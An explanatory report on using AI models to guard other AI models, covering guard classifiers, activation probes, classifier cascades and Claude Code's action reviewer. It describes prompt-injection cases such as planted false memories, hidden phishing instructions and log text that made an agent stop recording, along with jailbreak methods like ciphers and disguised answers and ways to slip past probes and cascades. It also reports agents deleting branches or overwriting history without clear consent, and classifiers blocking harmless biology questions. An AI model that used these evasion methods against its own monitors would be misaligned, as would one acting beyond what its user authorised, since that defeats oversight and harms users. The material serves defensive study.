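# Using AI models to defend AI systems, and the risk that defender and attacker share weaknesses

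## What a model-based defence is and what it defends against

A model-based defence is a safeguard in which one AI model checks the work of another. Companies use these defences for chat assistants and for agents (systems built on a language model that carry out tasks with tools such as a mail client or a browser). Developers train the protected model, which does the user's work, to refuse harmful requests and disregard instructions from strangers. This training does not hold against every input, so they add other models as safeguards. These models often descend from the same base model as the protected one or learned from the same data. An input that defeats one of them may therefore defeat several, so the number of safeguards in a system can be a poor guide to its strength.

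### One request, from inbox to outbox

An assistant might be able to read a user's mail, open web pages, send messages and keep notes about the user between sessions. The user might ask it to read the unread mail about an office move, look up the removal firm's prices online and send a colleague a summary.

An attack can begin with the request itself, because the attacker may be the user. Someone who wants help with a fraud, which the developer forbids, might phrase the request so that the model helps despite its training. A jailbreak is an input that a user gives a model to make it produce what its developer forbids. A defending model can check the request before it reaches the protected model, or the answer before it reaches the user.

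Even when the user is honest, the notes an assistant loads at the start of a session may already be corrupt. The Hacker News' *New MemGhost Attack Plants Persistent False Memories in AI Agents* (2026) describes a research tool that writes a single email to make an agent save a false fact about its user, not mention the change, and act on it in a later session. Across 56 test cases, the whole chain succeeded in 87.5% of runs against OpenClaw, an open-source agent, when the agent ran in the background on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The tests started with the email already in the inbox, so they don't account for spam filtering. A defender can check a note when the agent writes it and again when the agent loads it.

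Anyone who has the user's address can also put text in front of the model by email, and that text may contain instructions, for example to forward private messages to an outsider. If the assistant follows them, it has fallen to prompt injection, in which instructions planted in content a model reads divert it from its user's task to the attacker's. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines the attacker as a third party, neither the user nor the AI. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body, also counts malicious text that the user types, which it calls "direct" prompt injection. The narrower definition is more useful to a builder because it makes clear whom to distrust. It separates prompt injection, where the user is usually the victim, from jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker.

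Attackers already send such mail. The security firm Barracuda analysed a phishing campaign whose messages carried a lure for the human recipient and hidden instructions for the assistant that summarises the inbox, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (2026), though Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was. An attacker can also hide instructions in the removal firm's web page, or in the output of any compromised tool that feeds the model's context. A defending model can inspect what a tool returns before the protected model reads it.

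To succeed, the attack must also get the assistant to do something. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) says an attacker needs both a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. Here the mail is the source and the ability to send messages is the sink. A defender can therefore also compare the outgoing message with what the user asked for before the assistant sends it. After the message is sent, another defender can search the session's records to find out what happened and cut off the assistant's access.

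### The four kinds of defender

A guard model is a separate model that classifies inputs, outputs or whole exchanges as allowed or not. Guard models began as fine-tuned general-purpose models, and many are still made this way. When Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) built a guard model at Meta, described in *Llama Guard*, the available tools came from the moderation of online posts. Those tools enforced a fixed policy, used small models and did not distinguish user requests from assistant responses. The Meta team fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a general-purpose language model, on three quarters of a set of 13,997 labelled prompt-and-response pairs. The model's input includes the policy as a list of categories in plain language. The model outputs "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability of that first word serves as a score. Bassani and Sanchez (2025), in *On Guardrail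 Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, tested 13 guard models, all fine-tuned from Llama, Granite, Mistral or Gemma models. Meta's Llama Guard series alone accounted for 87% of guard-model downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face as of February 2025.

A probe does without the text. As the protected model processes an input, it produces a long list of numbers, its activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word), and a probe is a small classifier that reads these. In the simplest design that Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe, the probe multiplies each token's activations $x_j$ by learned weights $w$ and averages over the $n$ tokens:

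$$f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j$$

The system converts $f$ into a score between 0 and 1 and intervenes if the score exceeds a threshold. The protected model already computes its activations, so this small sum is the only extra computation. The research informed Google's use of probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

An action reviewer approves or blocks each action an agent proposes before the action runs. For the office move, it would receive a draft message and a recipient, and would have to judge whether the user's request accounts for both. The auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, includes such a reviewer.

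A defender agent has its own tools. If the assistant wrote to an unknown address, a defender agent could search the logs, trace the message back to the planted mail, quarantine that mail and suspend the assistant's right to send. This work involves reading text that attackers wrote. In Clubic's *Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA* (2026), Adrien Merveille of the security firm Check Point recounts how a company used AI agents to look for attacks in its security logs. Intruders got text into those logs, and an agent mistook it for an order and stopped recording their activity. The story is second-hand, but it describes ordinary prompt injection, through logs instead of mail.

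### Why use models, and at what cost

Fixed rules can stop some attacks. A rule that lets the assistant write only to approved recipients works however the attacker words the email. The Frontier Model Forum advises keeping such controls outside the model because detection alone is not dependable enough. But the same rule would stop the user from writing to anyone new through the assistant, and it wouldn't stop the assistant from sending the wrong attachment to an approved colleague.

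Rules about wording work less well. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest in which 839 participants attacked a simulated email assistant much like the one above. The contest produced 208,095 distinct attack texts, and one method of grouping them by wording left 92,615 outside any group. No list of forbidden phrases will cover that much variety. Ordinary work mail is also full of instructions, and many of the successful attacks read like a request from a colleague.

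Model-based defences can still miss many attacks. The organisers later replayed 25,323 attacks that had triggered the assistant's send tool. A production text classifier from Microsoft caught 60% to 68% of them, depending on its version. Probes caught 76% to 95%, depending on the model whose activations they read, and a language model prompted to look for injections caught 99.4%. None of the three raised a false alarm on the harmless synthetic mails in the test. OpenAI also reports that filters that sort incoming text into malicious and regular usually miss fully developed attacks, because detecting one amounts to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

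The best detector in the contest was also much more expensive to run. Kramár and colleagues note that a monitor as capable as the protected model can double the cost of a service, whereas their probes matched language-model classifiers at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Probes also have trouble with unfamiliar inputs, and those trained on short texts did badly on long ones. One compromise is to let the probe decide the clear cases and pass the doubtful ones to a language model. In Kramár and colleagues' tests, this combination made fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars were wide. Defences also make users wait longer and block some harmless requests, and attackers can target any added model that reads their text.

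### Counting misses and false alarms

Say the assistant receives 1,000 messages, of which 20 carry planted instructions. A guard flags 15 of the 20 and misses 5, so its false negative rate, the share of harmful cases it lets through, is 25%. It also flags 49 of the 980 harmless messages, a false positive rate of 5%. Because attacks are rare, even that rate means that 49 of the guard's 64 alarms are false. The protected model ignores the planted instructions in 3 of the 5 messages the guard missed and follows them in the other 2. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, is therefore 2 in 20, or 10%.

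Moving the guard's threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. Some guards also achieve a low false negative rate by treating odd-looking text as dangerous. In Bassani and Sanchez's tests, the Granite Guardian models almost never missed harmful requests with typos, but they often flagged harmless requests with typos.

It is easy to confuse a guard's false negative rate with the attack success rate of the whole system. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of guardrails against jailbreaks, keep them apart: an attack succeeds only if the guard allows it and the protected model's response also meets the attacker's goal. In the example,

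$$\text{attack success} = \frac{5}{20} \times \frac{2}{5} = 10\%.$$

Bassani and Sanchez tested guards with no protected model behind them, so in their results the two rates coincide.

It matters as much whether a success rate counts attempts or scenarios. In the system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic gave an automated attacker 200 tries at each of 40 coding scenarios. The attacker succeeded in 9.26% of its attempts but got through at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios. Low rates can also mislead because an attacker can easily send the same planted email to many inboxes. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* (2025) treats even a 1% success rate as a meaningful risk. At that rate, an email sent to 1,000 inboxes with such assistants would hijack about ten of the assistants.

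### Three relations in which weaknesses can be shared

Suppose the protected model would follow 8 of the 20 planted mails without a guard. If the guard's misses are unrelated to the model's, the model should follow about 2 of the 5 mails that get past the guard, as above, for an attack success rate of 10%. If the two share a weakness, those 5 may all be among the 8, and attack success then rises to 25%, although neither model has become any worse on its own. Attacks that get past the guard can also be less likely to work on the model. In the first phase of *LLMail-Inject*, about 19% of the detected attacks triggered the send tool, compared with 4% of the undetected ones. Abdelnabi and colleagues read this as a trade-off between evading detection and achieving the attack's goal.

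**Defender and protected model.** When a company runs a Llama chat model behind Llama Guard, both models are derived from Llama. Bassani and Sanchez tested guard models with attack methods designed for general-purpose models. With one method, adding a single token got past the guards 44.5% of the time on average. They had adapted the method to the guards, so the figure shows that the two kinds of model share a type of flaw, but not how often the same input would defeat both.

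An attacker can use a model as a surrogate, a stand-in for the real target that the attacker is free to study. For example, Anthropic's testers developed browser attacks against Claude Opus 4.7 and then ran them on newer models. With safeguards off, 29 of 1,100 attempts succeeded against the Fable 5.1 product, which passes some requests to older models. Opus 4.8 handled only 11% of the attempts but accounted for 20 of the 29 successes, a success rate of about one in six, compared with one in a hundred elsewhere. This may be because Opus 4.8 is closely related to Opus 4.7, or it may simply be easier to attack.

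The attacker's model can also act as an agent that writes and refines the attacks. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker that the company trained from its own frontier models to test its browser agent. In one example, the user asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, but an email the attacker had written led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI built this attacker to improve its defences, but outsiders can also build attackers on the public models of the company they are attacking.

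Guards built separately can share weaknesses. Llama Guard and Granite Guardian come from different companies and different base models, but enciphered requests reliably evaded every guard that Bassani and Sanchez tested, so placing one of these two behind the other would have added little protection against such requests. Bassani and Sanchez suggest that the cause is the training data, because most available guards learned from material derived from a single collection of conversations, HH-RLHF, which probably contained no ciphers. Defenders that examine different inputs may share fewer weaknesses. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes guards fine-tuned from Claude models, found that the errors of a separate classifier and a probe on a model's internal activations were more independent than those of two separate classifiers.

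Placing two checks at different points in a system is only limited evidence that they fail independently. In its system card for Claude Opus 5 (2026), Anthropic states that its checks on incoming data and outgoing actions "fail independently" because they act at different places. An attack does have to pass both, but if the models behind the checks are derived from the same earlier model, they may share its weaknesses. The card's browser tests don't show whether the checks fail independently, because the card gives no browser results for either check alone. About 4% of attempts on Opus 5 succeeded with both checks off, and none succeeded with both on.

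## Training and tuning a guard classifier

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are guard models that screen conversations with Claude for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) built the first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers*, to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that work on nearly every question in a domain. They reasoned that a novice would need detailed answers to a long series of questions to build a weapon, and would have no way of checking them. A guard can therefore let an occasional answer through and still serve its purpose.

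### From written rules to training examples

The procedure starts with a constitution, a document that lists kinds of content in plain language. For the chemical-weapons classifier, it lists content to block, such as acquiring restricted chemicals, purifying them or scaling up their production, and content to allow, such as the properties of household chemicals or the chemistry of baking. The allowed list also includes phishing scams and fake identity documents, which are harmful but outside this classifier's job. A classifier that flagged all harmful content would be hard to tune. Sharma and colleagues call the allowed list essential for limiting refusals of harmless requests.

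A language model then turns the rules into examples. Sharma and colleagues used a "helpful-only" model, a version of Claude without the training that makes it refuse. It wrote requests in every category, then both harmful and harmless answers to them. Even this model sometimes refused or went off topic, so another model filtered out the refusals, which would otherwise have been mislabeled in the training set. The team also added a pool of harmless text, which came from contractors rather than customers' conversations.

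Examples made this way resemble one another too closely, so the team varied them. They translated and paraphrased the text, changed the instructions around it, and applied known jailbreak techniques, alone and in combination. They also had the helpful-only model write new attacks from descriptions of known techniques, some very long or spread over several turns. Bad attack examples can make a classifier worse, so the team recommends keeping only attacks that get a harmful answer from the helpful-only model. In their experiments, classifiers generally became more robust with more training data, more kinds of variation and a larger base model.

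A developer who wants to forbid something new can edit the list and generate the examples again, which is much faster than collecting and labelling real attacks. But the method builds in some of the overlap this report is about. In the prototype, Claude models wrote the training examples, and the classifiers were built from the same Claude model they protected. A style of attack that Claude models seldom write could be missing from the training data of every classifier made this way.

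### Stopping an answer while the model writes it

The first version used an input classifier, which checked the user's whole prompt, and an output classifier, which checked only the protected model's answer. Without the prompt, the output classifier could not interpret answers written in a code that the prompt had set up. The team therefore trained the input classifier to block prompts that tried to set up such a code.

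Users expect an answer to appear as the model writes it, which means the output classifier cannot wait for the end. After every token it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer as soon as one estimate exceeds the threshold. The difficulty is that the training labels apply to whole answers. Let $z_t$ be the classifier's raw score after token $t$, and let $\sigma$ be the function that squeezes a raw score into the range from 0 to 1. The obvious method trains each $\sigma(z_t)$ to match the label of the whole answer. In use, however, the highest score so far decides the outcome, because the system cannot take back a decision to stop. Training on the highest score alone proved unstable, since only one token in each answer then contributes to learning. Sharma and colleagues blended the two:

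$$p_t = (1-\omega)\,\sigma(z_t) + \omega \max_{s \le t} \sigma(z_s)$$

The weight $\omega$ starts at 0 and reaches 1 three-quarters of the way through training, which shifts the classifier from the stable method to the one that matches how it is used.

An output classifier can correctly flag a harmful answer but stop it only after the user has seen harmful text. To measure how often this happens, the team took 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, of which the system blocked 96.7%. They cut off each answer that the output classifier had caught at the point where it fired, and checked the text a user would already have seen. That text was harmful in 117 cases, or 1.17% of the attempts. The team also traced one tester's apparent universal jailbreak to a bug in the software around the classifier, which let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had fired.

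### What the 2025 tests found

To test the prototype, Sharma and colleagues gave testers ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got answers to them all. The team estimates that the 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours on it. None of their 113 reports got all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model gives, although nine reports got more than six. Several of the best reports scored well because of weaknesses in the grading, such as giving credit to very long answers that happened to contain many of the expected terms. The prototype was never a candidate for deployment because it refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic.

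The team then made a version that a company could run. They based the classifiers on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, lengthened the list of allowed content, reset the thresholds and narrowed the subject to chemical weapons. On about 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks, the success rate was 86% without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The classifiers raised computing costs by 23.7%. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which Anthropic reported in its announcement of the work (2025) was not statistically significant. The refusal rate depends heavily on how much the constitution forbids. When the team applied the same improved methods to the prototype's wider range of weapons, the classifiers refused about 1.74% of traffic.

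A fixed set of synthetic attacks does not adapt to the defence, so in February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a guarded model for a week. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants had by the end, one of them with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. Anthropic points out that the challenge was easier than a real attack because an automatic grader showed participants when an answer was detailed enough, and because the company did not patch the classifiers during the week. Even so, a builder could have learned little from the 4.4% figure about how long the system would hold out against several hundred motivated people.

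### Choosing a threshold when attacks are rare

A rise of 0.38 points in refusals sounds small, but attacks are rarer still. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service handles one million exchanges and 100 of them are attacks. Its guard catches 90% of the attacks and wrongly flags 0.4% of the harmless exchanges:

$$100 \times 0.90 = 90 \text{ catches}, \qquad 999{,}900 \times 0.004 \approx 4{,}000 \text{ false alarms}$$

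Only about one flag in 45 is an attack. A company that suspended every flagged user would be suspending innocent people almost every time.

A second classifier can remove many of these false alarms without raising the threshold. Suppose a slower, more accurate model checks the 4,090 flagged exchanges, and the system blocks only those it flags again. If it confirms 95% of the attacks and 5% of the false alarms, the system blocks about 86 of the 90 flagged attacks and 200 of the 4,000 flagged harmless exchanges. The system catches slightly fewer attacks than before because the second model can reject correct flags but doesn't check the exchanges that the first model let through.

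The builder can recover those lost catches by making the first stage flag more exchanges, since a flag there no longer means a refusal. If it flags 98% of attacks and 5% of harmless exchanges, the second stage reads about 50,000 exchanges. Most of these are easier to clear than the original 4,000, so the second stage might wrongly confirm only 1% of the harmless ones.

| Arrangement (invented figures) | Attacks blocked, of 100 | Harmless exchanges blocked | Exchanges the second stage reads |
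|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 90 | 4,000 | none |
| Same classifier, then a second stage | 86 | 200 | 4,090 |
| Looser first stage, then a second stage | 93 | 500 | 50,100 |

The last arrangement beats the single classifier on both measures, and its expensive model processes only 5% of the traffic. In this design, called a classifier cascade, both stages must flag an attack before the system blocks it, so an attacker needs to fool only one of them. In a layered defence, any one safeguard can stop an attack. Shared mistakes also do a different kind of harm in a cascade, because if both stages wrongly flag the same harmless chemistry questions, the second will clear few of the first's false alarms.

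Builders have to decide how much each kind of error matters. Sharma and colleagues set limits on false alarms, such as at most half a percentage point of extra refusals on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. Within those limits, they chose the pair of thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks. Kramár and colleagues, who built Google's probes for detecting cyberattack requests, instead minimised a weighted average of error rates. They gave a weight of 50 to false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 to missed attacks, and 2 to false alarms on harmless security questions, where they considered occasional mistakes acceptable.

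These weights count the false positive rate ten times as heavily as the false negative rate. In the invented traffic, one missed attack raises the false negative rate by 1/100, while one false alarm raises the false positive rate by about one millionth. Each missed attack would therefore still count about a thousand times as much as each false alarm.

### Judging an answer together with its question

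By 2026 Anthropic's testers had found two kinds of attack that exploited the use of separate classifiers for input and output. Some attackers scattered a request through harmless-looking material and had the protected model reassemble it. Others had the model disguise its answer so that it looked innocent when read without the prompt. Disguising the answer makes the model less accurate, because it has to work on the problem and maintain the disguise at the same time. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of a set of hard science questions correctly under normal conditions, 32.3% under one such attack and 49% under another. The gap between the two attacks is worrying, since it suggests that a patient attacker could find one that reduces accuracy even less.

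The team replaced the pair of classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and then scores the answer in that context as the model writes it. The existing input classifier did this well without special training. Testers then looked for high-risk vulnerabilities, defined as attacks that get the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. They found 2 in 226,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the older pair. That is about half the rate, though two discoveries are too few for a reliable estimate. The exchange classifier also used 50% more compute than the pair, because a larger model now read the answers.

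A cascade cost 5.4 times less than the exchange classifier, although part of that saving came from newer base models and better engineering. A small classifier screened every exchange and passed about 10% of them to a second classifier, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, that cost about three times as much per exchange. Because the first classifier ran on every exchange, it accounted for about 77% of the total cost. Testers found vulnerabilities at almost the same rate as before, but experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

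### How a linear probe works

Most of the remaining compute went to the small classifier that read everything, so the team used a linear probe for that task instead. The probe scores each token by a weighted sum of its activations. For example, if a model had only two activations per token and the probe's weights were 2 and −1, a token with activations 3 and 1 would score 5, and a token with activations 0 and 2 would score −2. Training adjusts the weights until tokens from harmful exchanges tend to score high and tokens from harmless ones low. Geometrically, the weights define a direction in activation space, and the score measures how far along it the model's current state lies.

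Anthropic's probe reads every layer of the protected model at once. *Constitutional Classifiers++* estimates the computation this would take for Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. Probing all of its layers takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running even a small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion operations per token, more than 20,000 times as many.

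The builder still has to combine the token scores into one decision about an exchange, and the method matters a great deal for long inputs. Averaging the scores dilutes a short harmful request in a long prompt. Kramár and colleagues' averaging probe missed 99% of the attacks buried in large amounts of code. Using only the highest token score makes a probe sensitive to stray peaks, and one such probe wrongly flagged 44% of long harmless prompts. The team settled on a more elaborate probe that averages scores over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest window average. It missed 3% of the long attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the long harmless prompts, even though the team had trained it only on short prompts.

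Anthropic's probe has to give its verdict while the answer is still appearing, which creates a further problem. Imagine two conversations that begin with the same harmless paragraph, after which one turns to weapons. The labels cover whole conversations, so the same paragraph counts once as harmful and once as harmless, and ordinary training pushes its score towards 50%. The team's remedy was to average the raw scores over 16 tokens, giving $\bar z_t$, and then to weight each position's share of the training error by

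$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

where the constant $\tau$ controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. The harmless opening now has a low score and hardly counts, so the probe can leave it low. A confident false alarm in a harmless conversation, by contrast, gets a large weight and a large penalty. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, attacks succeeded against this probe about 1.4% of the time, nearly matching the Haiku 4.5 classifier. The probe did flag more harmless scientific requests.

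It is less clear how well this holds up against an attacker who knows about the probe. Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool than text classifiers, because an attacker can manipulate a model's final output much more easily than its internal representations. This is plausible, since a model can hardly give a detailed answer about a toxin without representing the toxin in its activations. But a jailbreak works by changing those same activations until the model answers instead of refusing, and they are the probe's only input. An attacker can look for inputs that get the answer while keeping the probe's score, a single weighted sum, low. Kramár and colleagues' chosen probe missed 42% of requests that another model had rewritten to disguise them, about twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash missed when reading the text. A separate classifier computes its own activations from the text, so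 an attacker who wants to fool it as well has to change the activations of a second model.

### The production system

Anthropic's final design combines the two. A probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 screens every exchange and escalates suspicious ones to a classifier based on Haiku 4.5. The decision then rests on a weighted average of the two raw scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

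The average lets strong evidence from the text classifier outweigh a middling score from the probe, or the reverse, but it applies only to escalated exchanges. An attack that keeps the probe's score below the first threshold never reaches the text classifier, even if that classifier would have detected it. The builder can lower the first threshold to shrink this gap, but the second stage then runs more often. In a month of production traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges.

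*Constitutional Classifiers++* compares the four designs, with the team's own rebuild of the 2025 pair as the baseline for cost.

| Design | Relative cost of the safeguard | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 test queries | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
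| Cascade with probe | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The evidence that the system saves computation is strong. The final version of the paper, published in the proceedings of ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, reports that it uses 40 times less computation than the exchange classifier. Anthropic estimates that the system would add about 1% to the cost of serving Claude Opus 4.

Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop, which is true compared with the 2025 figure of 0.38 points. The drop is only about a third compared with the rebuilt version of the old system in the table, and the cascade without a probe refused even fewer exchanges. The 0.05% also comes from a shadow deployment, in which the system scored live traffic without blocking any of it.

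The evidence that the new system is more robust is weaker than it looks in the table. Testers spent about 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts. They found no universal jailbreak and one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover. At the earlier cascade's rate, we would expect the same number of attempts to find between one and two such vulnerabilities, so finding one doesn't show that adding the probe made the system harder to break. At the 2025 pair's rate, we would expect between three and four, so an improvement over that system is more plausible but still unproven. The test does support the conclusion that Anthropic made the system far cheaper to run without any visible loss of protection.

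### Retuning after release

Anthropic faced the same trade-off when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It judged that the model could seriously help someone develop a biological weapon, so it chose to block almost all biology questions at launch. The system handed flagged requests to a less capable model instead of ending the conversation, which makes each false alarm less disruptive for the user and so allows a lower threshold. ilSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic had expected fewer than 5% of sessions to trigger this fallback, and that an immunologist set off the safeguards with standard cancer terminology. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" also set them off.

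A higher threshold would have let through more harmless biology questions, but also more dangerous ones. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company instead rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts on the changes, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. Biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, because the same request can serve a drug developer or a weapons programme. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally fires on harmful and dual-use content, but it gives no false negative rate for either version, so outsiders can't tell how much of the drop came from better discrimination and how much from a narrower safety margin (the probably harmless requests that the company blocks as a precaution).

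Anthropic accepted more false alarms in cybersecurity. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* says that a new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. For the more capable Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for cybersecurity. It reports that Fable 5.1 produces fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch, but the newer model's safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

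## Having a second model review an agent's actions

A guard classifier looks for forbidden content, but an agent can do serious damage with a command that contains none. Deleting a folder, for example, may be routine or disastrous depending on what the user wanted. Claude Code first dealt with this by asking the user's permission before it ran most commands, but many people stopped reading the requests. Users approved 93% of them, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), and some turned the requests off altogether. An action reviewer is a second model that decides in the user's place whether to allow a command.

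### What the reviewer may read

If the assistant handling the office move tries to follow an emailed instruction to forward private messages to a stranger, whether a reviewer stops it depends heavily on what the reviewer can read.

If the reviewer reads the mail, the planted instruction may mislead it just as it misled the assistant, especially if the two models come from the same family. If it reads the assistant's explanation, it may accept a plausible but false reason why the removal firm needs those messages. A reviewer that reads only the user's request and the outgoing message doesn't see that explanation, and a request to compare prices plainly doesn't cover forwarding private mail. But it can't tell whether an unfamiliar address came from the removal firm's website or from the attacker.

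In Claude Code's auto mode, a reviewer model replaces permission requests to the user. Anthropic chose to show the reviewer only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, such as the commands it wants to run. The software removes the agent's explanations and the tool results. Anthropic compared this design with two alternatives on a set of real cases in which the agent had overstepped. A reviewer that also read the agent's messages and the tool results did worse, perhaps because a longer record is harder to read and the agent's framing influences the decision. A reviewer that read only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

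The chosen design also has a drawback. If the user says "cancel my job" and the agent proposes to cancel a specific job number, the reviewer can't determine whether the agent looked that number up or invented it. Anthropic accepts this drawback in exchange for resistance to prompt injection.

The isolation is also incomplete. The reviewer has to read commands written by an agent that may be hijacked. According to *Permission modes*, part of Anthropic's current product documentation, the reviewer now also reads CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions that the agent loads too. Anthropic makes auto mode ignore reviewer settings stored in a project's folder, because a downloaded project could otherwise come with its own exceptions. A project's CLAUDE.md raises a similar concern, because anyone who can edit it can put the same text in front of both models.

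### The path of an action through auto mode

Auto mode first uses a screen to check the web pages, files and other output that tools return for attempts to hijack the agent. Anthropic calls this screen a probe but does not say whether it reads activations, as the probes in the previous section do. The screen leaves suspicious text in place and adds a warning to distrust it and return to the user's request, so it helps only if the agent heeds the warning.

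When the agent proposes an action, the software sorts it into one of three tiers:

- **Tier 1** covers actions that can't change anything, such as searching files, and actions that the user's own rules allow. Auto mode suspends rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code, because otherwise the most dangerous commands would skip the reviewer.
- **Tier 2** covers edits to files inside the project folder. These run without review, on the reasoning that the user can inspect and undo them with version control.
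- **Tier 3** covers everything else, including most shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project. These go to the reviewer.

The reviewer makes up to two passes over an action. In the first, it is instructed to err on the side of blocking and gives a one-word verdict without reasoning. If it flags the action, it reasons step by step in a second pass and makes the final decision. The input to the two passes differs only in the last instruction, so the system can reuse most of the computation. This is another classifier cascade, but unlike the probe and text classifier in Anthropic's chemical-weapons safeguard, both passes use the same model and the same text, so the second is not independent of the first.

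The reviewer checks each action against a list of block rules, then a list of exceptions, and then what the user authorised. The block rules cover actions such as destroying data, sending internal data outside, switching off logging and skipping the checks on shared systems. The reviewer is supposed to judge a command by its effect rather than its wording. For example, if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the reviewer should judge the contents of the script.

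In one case from Anthropic's log of past incidents, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a piece of software, and it may exist on the user's computer, on a shared server or both. The agent listed the branches on the server, selected some by a pattern in their names and issued a command to delete them.

In auto mode, the list of branches would pass through the screen, which should find nothing hostile in it. The delete command changes data and isn't a file edit, so it would go to tier 3. The reviewer would see the user's four words and the command, but not the list. The first pass would flag the deletion. The second would find that the deletion is irreversible and no exception applies, then check whether the user had authorised it. The user may have meant only the branches on their own computer, so the system would block the command. The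 agent would receive the refusal with an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the block. It could delete only the local branches or ask the user, whose answer might authorise the original command.

Because the agent can carry on after a refusal, a false alarm usually leads to only one more attempt. A hijacked agent could also keep trying, so auto mode pauses and goes back to asking the user after 3 consecutive refusals or 20 in total. In March, a run with nobody present ended when it reached either limit. According to the current documentation, such a run now continues, although the refused actions are still blocked. An unattended agent therefore has no fixed limit on how many variants of an action it can try.

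Agents can also pass work to other agents, called subagents. A subagent receives its instructions from the first agent, but to a reviewer watching only the subagent, these look like instructions from the user. Auto mode therefore reviews the task before the first agent hands it over, while it is still clear that the agent chose it. It then reviews each of the subagent's actions as usual. When the subagent finishes, the reviewer checks its work once more, because the subagent may have read something hostile. If this check flags the work, the first agent still receives the result, with a warning attached.

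### Why most misses concern consent

In March, Anthropic reported how the first pass performed alone and how the two passes performed together.

| Test set | Kind of error | First pass alone | Both passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases of an agent overstepping | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

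The second pass removed about 95% of the false alarms, but it also overruled some correct alarms. The 17% is about 9 of the 52 cases, and with so few cases the true rate could be roughly 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused an action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so they exclude any overstepping that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to the action. One user had asked the agent to clean up a pull request (a proposed change to shared code), and the reviewer treated this as permission to overwrite the code's history. In other cases, the reviewer treated a user's earlier approval of one similar action as standing approval. Anthropic tried to fix the problem by rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed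 its drawbacks.

Consent is the harder problem, probably because the reviewer has to work out what a person meant by a few words, whereas it can often recognise a dangerous command from the command itself. Reasoning at length may make this worse by giving the model more chances to find a reading of the person's words that permits the action. That would help explain why the second pass misses more than the first, though Anthropic hasn't tested the explanation.

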